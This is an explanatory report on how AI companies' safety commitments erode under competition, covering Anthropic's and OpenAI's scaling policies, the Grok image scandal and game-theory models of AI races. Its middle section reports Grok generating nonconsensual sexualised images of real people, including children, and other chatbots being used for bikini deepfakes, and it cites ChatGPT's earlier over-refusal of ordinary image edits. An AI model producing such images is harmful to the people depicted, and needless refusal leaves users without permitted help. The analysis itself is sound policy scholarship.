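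OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for any release are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' safeguards. A rival's careless release could therefore influence an ordinary decision without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its requirements.

### Who wrote the clause first

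Anthropic had explicitly rejected this reasoning in September 2023. It measured a model's danger against what people could do without advanced AI, and excluded other companies' language models from the comparison to avoid a "race to the bottom". The only exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only after consulting governments.

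A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described a general framework of this kind, with a broader exception. In a passage quoted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, METR suggested that a company might continue if other developers posed unacceptable risks and it had tried all other remedies, including lobbying hard for regulation. The company should then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

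Anthropic added a general competitor clause to its policy on 15 October 2024, six months before OpenAI, and put it in a footnote. Under the clause, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, because Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would be small. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic described the "most notable changes" in that version under eleven headings in its changelog and did not mention the footnote.

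OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's in some ways. Anthropic could act when a rival was merely on track to pass a threshold, and it did not promise to stay more careful than that rival. But OpenAI left out the commitment to lobby for regulation, the part of Anthropic's clause that might have helped fix the underlying problem.

| Date | Author | When rivals' behaviour matters | Duties attached |
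|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | Only in an extreme emergency | Consult governments; explain publicly where possible |
| 26 September 2023 | METR (proposal) | Others pose unacceptable risks and other remedies have failed | Tell employees, board and authorities that the work is unsafe |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk; lobby the US government |
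| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | A rival has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | No meaningful increase in risk; announce the change; stay more protective than the rival |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | In deciding whether Anthropic has any duty to delay | Publish a comparison with rivals if it relies on one; get board and trust approval if the comparison is decisive |

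OpenAI clearly knew Anthropic's 2024 text, because it noted in its own framework that two of its internal reports paralleled Anthropic's updated policy. It also credited Meta's framework with informing its criteria for tracked risks, but it credited nobody for the competitor clause. OpenAI could plausibly have borrowed the clause from Anthropic, but METR had proposed the idea before either company adopted it, and any developer could have taken it from METR.

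### What Anthropic gave up

Until February 2026, Anthropic's default was to pause. In 2023, it committed to pausing and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to. The 2024 version of its policy kept the pause commitment. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had, the company would not train any equally or more capable model until that security was in place. If temporary measures also failed, it would delete the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

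Parts of the policy had already weakened. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found lapses besides the late evaluations it admitted in October 2024. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area, Anthropic's tests did not include the required safety margin, which was meant to give warning well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk. The new policy replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement, because Anthropic did not think anyone could yet measure such a margin reliably.

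In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each danger level before building models at the level below. It argued that dangerous abilities do not naturally arrive in neat levels. That may be true, but the promise had also required the company to decide what was too dangerous before it had a model to sell. In May Anthropic switched on its third level of safeguards for the first time. Under the original promise, it would have needed to define the fourth level's tests by then.

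On 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It now recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models are safe at each threshold, but it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations on its own. It promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever other companies do.

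Two kinds of document replaced the pause commitment. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets public goals and grades its progress, but the goals are "not hard commitments". In Risk Reports, published every three to six months, it assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify those dangers. Outside experts must review a report if it covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Outsiders could learn a good deal more from these reports than from the old policy, but Anthropic can now publish a report describing a serious risk and continue without pausing.

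### How the "significant lead" condition works

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. In February 2026 it defined such models as ones that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into a single year.

In one situation, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic does not define "significant" or "soon".

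Anthropic has to delay a model in this way only while its lead is significant, and the delay shrinks that lead. Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead, needs a year to make its model safe, and considers a lead of under three months insignificant. If its rivals keep working at the same pace, Anthropic has to wait only six months and may then release the model with half the safety work unfinished.

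In the other situation, where every competitor that has or nearly has a highly capable model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their protections and to delay until it does. A single careless competitor cancels this duty. In a close race against such a competitor, neither promise applies, although that is when people worry most about companies cutting corners.

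Anthropic can also go ahead when it is unsure how it compares with its rivals. It has to wait only if it has "clear evidence" that it leads or "strong evidence" that its rivals are careful, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. If it goes ahead largely because other companies' models are just as dangerous, its board and the trust that looks after its public mission must approve the Risk Report.

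### Would a pause hand the field to less careful developers?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given the competition, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). Shopifreaks' *Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge to keep pace with rivals* (2026) reports that he also argued the company had to stay relevant to influence safety standards. Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

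In its announcement, Anthropic gave more weight to practical problems. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. Some of the safeguards it expected to need might also be impossible for one company to put in place alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

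The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He thought meeting the old requirements by then would have meant pausing, potentially for years, or something with a similar effect. He believed some companies not far behind would treat a pause as an opportunity. He is probably right, since OpenAI announced its classified-network deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and a technical lead would be at least as tempting as a government contract.

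It is less clear that Anthropic's rivals are much more dangerous than Anthropic. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Judging by those grades, the world would lose little if Anthropic paused and OpenAI or Google took the lead, but it would lose more if the pause helped xAI. OpenAI could also use Anthropic's argument to justify not pausing, by pointing to xAI, and if every company except the worst can do the same, none will pause.

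Anthropic's old policy also addressed this problem. The 2024 footnote would have let the company lower its requirements once a reckless rival appeared, and Anthropic conceded in 2026 that this had not yet happened. It could have kept the pause commitment and used the exception if needed.

The employee thought this option was defensible but leaned against it, because staff would have had to work towards two incompatible plans. He also feared that using the exception would alarm nobody and would teach other companies to scrap their promises when those became inconvenient. His concern about planning is reasonable, but the second is less convincing, because other companies could learn much the same lesson from Anthropic abandoning the promise before it had to pause. He also wrote that he hoped other companies would adopt similar policies, so if they drop their own pause commitments, Anthropic's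 rewrite may be part of the reason.

His best argument, which doesn't depend on competitors, is that a strict promise can bias the tests that are supposed to trigger it. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down or stop, which he thought could be extremely damaging to the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. But Anthropic could have addressed this problem and kept its promise to pause by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

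Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now saw AI companies' safety promises as worthless. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had created the race themselves by stalling regulation for years. He thought it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. Anthropic agrees that outside bodies should ideally govern all the leading developers, but it and its critics disagree about what a company owes the public while none exist.

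### Anthropic's revisions since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April, it stated that it remained free to pause, but this did not restore the old commitment. In the July version, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises do not cover. This is a statement of intent, so Anthropic could decide against a pause without breaking the policy.

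Other edits changed who oversees the company. In late April Anthropic gave its trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance receive the complete reports, and instead required that at least 200 employees receive them. It said some information was too sensitive to share more widely as the company grew.

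Anthropic also redefined some thresholds, including, in May, the one for new biological and chemical weapons. A model used to reach this threshold if it could "significantly help" teams with expert support. It now has to "functionally substitute" for scarce world-class specialists, which is harder. But the weapons now need only be capable of causing a catastrophe comparable to COVID-19, rather than one far worse. It is hard to say whether the threshold became stricter overall.

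The July change to the automated research threshold matters more because that threshold also determines which models are "highly capable" and so when Anthropic might have to delay. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if the pace of AI progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, for reasons that plausibly include automated research. The baseline is the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without much help from AI.

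If AI tools doubled researchers' output while other sources of progress shrank, the overall pace could stay the same. The July definition would not count this doubling, even though progress would be far slower without the tools. Anthropic said it wants to detect the start of a dramatic acceleration, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. That is sensible, but a company could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research well before then, and the duty to delay would not yet apply.

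### What the July 2026 index found

Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's index. They concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause if their models neared danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

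Axios noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. They include Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who warned of AI dangers at a UN conference the same week. The reviewers relied mostly on public material, and only five of the nine companies completed the institute's survey. Mistral, a French developer that received a failing grade, complained that the method penalised companies that let customers run and adapt models themselves.

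These objections affect the grades more than the finding about pauses, which anyone can check against the frameworks. Anthropic's texts clearly support the finding. OpenAI's support it less strongly, because the company removed the "medium" ceiling and added a competitor clause but kept a duty to halt development at the Critical level. Axios does not report when Google DeepMind and Meta made their changes, so the finding can't show whether either company moved before or after Anthropic.

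Meta also rose from sixth to fourth place in the index, even though it had weakened its commitment. The reviewers considered many things besides pause promises, so a company can improve its overall standing while giving itself more freedom to release a dangerous model.

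## Did limits on sexual content and realistic images of people fall in the same way?

Consumer rules on sexual content and images of real people make a useful comparison with the military bans because the buyers are different. The Pentagon could make the same demand of every supplier, whereas millions of people choose individually between ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. OpenAI and xAI both loosened their consumer rules in 2025, but there is little sign that Google or Meta followed. After a scandal over Grok in January 2026, xAI restored some limits, and two months later OpenAI shelved a plan to loosen its rules further.

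### OpenAI allows images of public figures

In March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT and changed its rule on public figures. It had tried to block all images of them in its earlier DALL·E models. It now allowed these images unless the person had opted out, according to company text that Willison quotes in *Introducing 4o image generation*. OpenAI said the images could be useful for education, satire and political speech. Public figures who objected to fake photographs of themselves now had to find out about the opt-out and use it.

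Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, described a wider move away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" and towards preventing real-world harm. In a post quoted by Willison (2025) in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, she argued that AI lab employees should not decide what people may create. She gave the example, reported by BGR, of ChatGPT refusing to make a person in a picture look heavier, as if being heavier were offensive. She also described tighter limits for people under 18 in the post.

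The reasons Jang gave for loosening OpenAI's limits were users' freedom and ChatGPT's past over-caution, so there is little evidence that the company did it to match rivals. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may have felt pressure from competitors such as xAI, which placed fewer restrictions on image generation. That is plausible because the two companies compete for the same users.

### xAI uses sexual content to attract users

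xAI went much further. In spring 2025 it asked staff who worked on its training data to sign a pledge to work with profane and sexual material, according to a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. The company then released sexualised AI companions and ignored internal warnings. One companion was Ani, an anime-style character that Hüseynzadə (2026), in *xAI attracted users with a sexual content strategy in its Grok chatbot*, describes as designed to provide emotional and sexual stimulation. In August 2025 xAI added "Spicy Mode", an opt-in setting for adult content, according to invideo's *How does Grok's content policy compare to ChatGPT and Gemini?* (2026).

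Dodds's *Inside Grok's pivot to porn* reports that former employees blamed the loosening on Elon Musk's wish to corner the market in sexual AI content. If they are right, competition drove the loosening, but xAI was trying to win users by offering something its larger rivals refused to provide, rather than matching what another company had done.

The company seems to have devoted few resources to controlling Grok's output. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*.

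### OpenAI plans an adult mode and shelves it

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon generate erotica for verified adults. OpenAI was already under scrutiny over ChatGPT's effects on its users, according to *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025). Altman told critics that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

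OpenAI planned to launch ChatGPT's adult-content feature in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechSpot. It delayed the launch twice, then shelved the project indefinitely in March after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date in September.

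Critics of the plan worried about unhealthy attachments to the chatbot and about minors seeing sexual content. OpenAI said it first wanted long-term research on how intimate chats affect people, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026). heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the risk also seemed too great for a feature that would add little to OpenAI's business.

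Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* also connects the decision to the Grok scandal. That is a reasonable guess, but OpenAI closed its video app Sora the same week to focus on other products, so it might have dropped the adult mode anyway.

### The Grok image scandal

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users found that they could get Grok to digitally undress a real person by posting a photograph of them with a short instruction. Grok often posted the result publicly on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit watchdog, estimated that Grok made three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them showing children, according to *OpenAI and Google Take Steps to Avoid Abusive AI Imagery*.

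Imran Ahmed, who runs the watchdog, told The New York Times (2026) that earlier "nudifying" tools had never been so easy to use or so closely tied to a large platform. On 6 January, X's head of product said four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images, and they may not have been the main cause. Still, there was no sign in those first days that users were leaving X in protest.

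In December 2025 WIRED reported that people were also using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures (cited in Mwende, 2025, *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*). Google's rules banned sexually explicit content, and OpenAI's banned altering someone's image without consent, so the problem was partly enforcement. But OpenAI also admitted that it had relaxed some limits on depicting adult bodies, according to Legal Service India.

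Reuters compared the chatbots in early 2026. Its reporters asked Grok to edit photographs of people who they said had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts in the second round of tests. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every identical or nearly identical request. In many of the prompts the reporters said that the subject was vulnerable or would be humiliated, as Malwarebytes noted, so these requests were easy to refuse. The test shows that the three rivals had not become as permissive as Grok, but not that they had closed the gaps WIRED found.

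*OpenAI and Google Take Steps to Avoid Abusive AI Imagery* reports that both companies strengthened their image safeguards after the scandal. Reuters did not include Claude in its comparison. Anthropic focuses on business customers, so it had less reason than OpenAI or Google to compete with Grok for these users.

### What regulators did and which limits came back

xAI's first response to press questions was the phrase "legacy media lies", according to Star Tribune's *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images*. Governments then acted quickly. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia did so the next day. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on 14 January.

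Later on 14 January, X announced new limits, which Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, sets out:

- Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country.
- Users could not generate new images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where this was illegal.
- Only paying subscribers could create or edit images, which would make abusers easier to identify.

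The limits had gaps at first. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reported that the changes did not cover the separate Grok assistant on X, and that people in Britain, France and Belgium could still make swimwear images the next morning. IBTimes UK reported in *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) that Grok was still hosting such deepfakes in June.

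xAI also kept its adult setting. It had restored limits on sexualising real people without giving up sexual content in general. Its rule on generating new images depended on local law, and a statement quoted by Taylor Wessing described obeying "the laws of any given country or state" as Grok's operating principle. This principle resembles the "all lawful uses" term that the Pentagon wanted, but for Grok it led to tighter restrictions wherever the law was strict.

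*The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) observed that the US federal government largely stood aside while its allies acted. Three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. On 26 January, the European Commission opened a case over whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February.

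Neither the British nor the European case had produced a penalty by the latest updates. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. On 14 October it narrowed its case to illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). By then X had fixed a separate fault that let some users see pornography without proving their age. A week later, Ofcom's chair told Parliament that X "has changed", according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

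The European case was still undecided in early December. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed under EU law mentioned Grok. In one of them, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

An EU ban on AI-made sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers tools built to make such images and systems sold without reasonable safeguards against making them, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains. The safeguard requirement matters more for competition between general chatbots, because no company can lawfully attract European users by leaving those safeguards out.

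The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce the EU's ban on AI nudification tools. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites remained accessible after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

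### Tighter rules for minors

OpenAI tightened its rules for minors while loosening them for adults. In September 2025, a month before Altman announced the adult mode, OpenAI released parental controls that included set hours when a teenager could not use ChatGPT. Relaxing a rule for adults without exposing children requires telling the two groups apart, so the adult mode depended on age checks that worked.

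On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) describes stricter limits on sexual content, violence, self-harm and eating disorders. The chatbot also must not suggest that it has personal feelings for a teenager, which is close to the opposite of xAI's design for Ani. Elgan complained that OpenAI could have given adults the same protections and chose not to.

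Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested the teen version, found failures in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). OpenAI had tightened its stated rules, but these results cast doubt on how much safer teenagers were in practice.

In November OpenAI added warnings and 24-hour suspensions for people who ask ChatGPT for material that sexualises children. It also gave selected companies free access to a tool that detects abusive images. In early tests with partners, the tool flagged 48% fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). Human reviewers would therefore have fewer innocent images to check, which makes it cheaper for other companies to tighten their controls.

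OpenAI's dates don't show which company moved first on protecting minors, since its competitors may have made similar changes earlier. X repaired its age checks after Ofcom raised the fault, so the regulator clearly prompted that change.

### Why the result differed from the military case

OpenAI's adult mode comes closest to a case of one company following another. Altman announced it after xAI had released its companions and Spicy Mode, and the two companies compete for the same users. But he defended it as a matter of adult freedom, and OpenAI never launched it. Google and Meta appear to have kept their limits on sexualising real people, and Google then tightened its safeguards.

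The buyers probably explain part of the difference. A company that refused the Pentagon's terms could lose the whole contract. A company whose chatbot won't write erotica loses some of the people who want it, but the chatbot may appeal more to parents, schools and employers. OpenAI apparently expected little revenue from the adult mode, so it could drop the plan without losing much money.

The harm was also much easier to see than in the military case. Strangers could find Grok's images on X, and the people in them could recognise themselves and complain. Military users work on closed networks, where outsiders may never learn what a model did. Several governments could also punish xAI for its images, whereas the US government was the military customer asking for fewer limits.

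The scandal and the legal pressure came within days of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. Legal pressure seems to have been the more immediate cause of xAI's retreat, because the company announced its main limits only after two countries had blocked Grok and regulators had opened investigations. But public outrage helped bring about those measures, and without it regulators might have taken much longer to act.

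## Why would one company's loosening push the next to follow?

Keeping ChatGPT's limits on erotica probably cost OpenAI little. When a restriction costs more, a company has to compare what it would earn with and without the rule, and both amounts may depend on what its rivals do. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that affect one another, helps show when one company's choice should change another's.

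### Two companies and one ban

Suppose two companies, Elm and Oak, both ban military uses of their models. The profits in this example are illustrative. If both keep the ban, each earns 65. If both drop it, each earns 50, because they compete for the same contracts and upset some of their staff and customers. If only one drops the ban, it earns 70 and the other earns 45.

Elm earns more by dropping the ban, whatever Oak does. If Oak keeps its ban, Elm earns 70 by dropping its own and 65 by keeping it. If Oak has dropped its ban, Elm earns 50 by dropping its own and 45 by keeping it. Oak faces the same choice, so both drop their bans and earn 50 each, although they would have earned 65 each if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

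Neither company is following the other here, though people often describe a race to the bottom this way. Elm gains 5 by dropping its ban whether or not Oak has dropped its own. Oak's decision hurts Elm, but it doesn't give Elm any extra reason to loosen its rules. If Elm drops its ban a month after Oak, it may just have taken a month longer to decide.

Now suppose a company earns only 60 by dropping the ban alone, perhaps because critics single it out. If Oak keeps its ban, Elm should keep its own, since it would earn 65 rather than 60. If Oak drops its ban, Elm should do the same, since it would earn 50 rather than 45. The outcome is now stable whether both companies keep the ban or both drop it, and Elm really would be matching Oak.

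A temporary shock can then do lasting damage. Suppose a government offers Oak a bonus of 10 for one year if it drops the ban. Oak accepts, because it now earns 70 by dropping alone, and Elm follows. When the bonus ends, Oak would earn only 45 by restoring its ban alone, so both bans stay dropped and each company earns 50. Even a rumour might be enough, because if Elm thinks Oak is more likely than not to drop its ban, Elm earns more on average by dropping its own.

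Reputation can have the opposite effect. If, under the original figures, a lone holdout gains an extra 10 from customers and staff who admire its stand, it earns 55. When Oak drops its ban, Elm now earns 55 by keeping its own and 50 by dropping it, so one company drops its ban and the other keeps it. Each would still rather be the one that drops it and earns 70, so both have a reason to move first.

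If the buyer then fines the holdout 20, the holdout earns 35 and both companies drop the ban again. An outsider would see Elm follow Oak, but Elm would have kept the ban without the fine.

| Case | Each, if both keep | Lone dropper | Lone holdout | Each, if both drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 65 | 70 | 45 | 50 | Both drop |
| Dropping alone pays less | 65 | 60 | 45 | 50 | Both keep or both drop |
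| Holdout gains reputation | 65 | 70 | 55 | 50 | One drops, one keeps |
| Holdout gains reputation but pays a fine | 65 | 70 | 35 | 50 | Both drop |

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon looks most like the case with the fine, because the company won some public approval but the government's punishment threatened far more revenue than the contract was worth. Anthropic kept its two bans anyway, so either it cared about something besides profit or it expected to escape most of the punishment.

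Nobody outside the companies knows the real payoffs, and in this example a change of ten units can alter the result. The order in which companies drop a rule therefore can't show which of these cases they are in.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI, in which a team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins.

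The winner's AI succeeds with probability s, the safety level the winning team chose, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to one another. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

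In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team cuts its safety level, s, by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But with n equal teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(e × n). If that formula gives more than 1, teams choose total safety.

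When μ and e both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 if there are two teams and 0.2 if there are five. A team in a crowded race probably won't win by being careful, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it has to give up enough safety that the runner-up won't try to overtake it. Its safety level is its lead divided by e. If its lead is 0.3 and e is 1, its safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

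The table applies the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues to four races and gives the chance of disaster in each.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

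More enmity always makes the race more dangerous. Raising μ makes skill matter more, so a team gains less by cutting corners and the race becomes safer. Extra teams usually add danger, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and μ at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

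*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that sharing the winnings works like reducing enmity. Suppose two companies each promise half of any enormous profits to good causes, and regard money going to those causes as 40% as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formula, enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. When μ is 1 and the companies know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster then falls from 67% to 49%. Bova and colleagues assume that the pledge takes effect only if every competitor joins.

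Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach the safety levels in the race model through a "ratchet effect", in which each team cuts its precautions slightly, then cuts them again as the others do the same. But they calculated only where this process would end, so their results can't show that companies really move this way, or how quickly.

Later economic models include reasons to hold back. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that the advantage of being first can make companies release AI too early, but that a company may instead wait and learn from a rival's experiments. OpenAI may have done this when it shelved its planned adult mode after the Grok image scandal. Market size also matters. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), firms race towards AGI (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual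 work) if the market is above a critical size, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

### Does it help to know what rivals are doing?

Armstrong and colleagues found that the race was safest when nobody knew anyone's capability. Fudenberg and Koh reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI. If the leading firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

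When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can hold back without a government forcing them to. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are stable, as they are for Elm and Oak when a firm that drops the ban alone gets only 60. Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain in their model when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that works in secret can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

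The two results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and can't react to one another. For them, information mostly reveals how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival speeds up, so each has less to gain by speeding up. AI companies can revise their rules at any time, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic in this respect. Their model also suggests that companies will find it hardest to sustain restraints that rivals can't see, such as testing windows, which are often unpublished.

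Information about safety can also speed up a rival. A company that warns the public about a dangerous ability in its model helps others prepare, but it also hints that it has made progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) showed that a competitor may respond by bringing forward its own research, even if it fully believes the warning. Companies with the most valuable leads lose the most from this, so they keep quiet more often. Paying companies to issue warnings produces more warnings, but it can also make rivals more likely to speed up after each one.

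Ding does not conclude that companies should stay silent. If a company's only reason to issue a warning is to prevent an accident that would also hurt the company, it will issue one only when it expects the benefit to outweigh the added danger from a faster rival.

There is some evidence that AI companies react quickly to news about competitors. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This shows that OpenAI changed its research priorities because of a rival, but not that it dropped a safety rule for the same reason.

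### How people played a simplified AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han tested whether people respond to a rival's risk-taking. They recruited 471 people online; 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Each person played a company racing against one other participant.

In each round, both players simultaneously chose "Safe" or "Unsafe". Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 units if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

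The winner could also lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of this was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Unsafe paid more in any single round, but it could be a bad choice over a whole game. Over nine rounds, the average game length, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units. Two who always chose Unsafe would each average about 61 units with the 10% maximum, 27 with the 60% maximum and 7 with the 90% maximum. So players in the two riskier groups had a strong shared interest in choosing Safe. Even so, they chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, compared with 64% in the 10% group.

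Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, and that people's general attitude to gambling would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The results about how players reacted to each other came from a later, exploratory analysis, so they are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

In that analysis, the opponent's last move was the best predictor of a player's next move. In one version, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. This looks like matching, but the strength of the link is uncertain. In another version, which allowed for differences between pairs of players, the link was less than half as strong and narrowly missed statistical significance.

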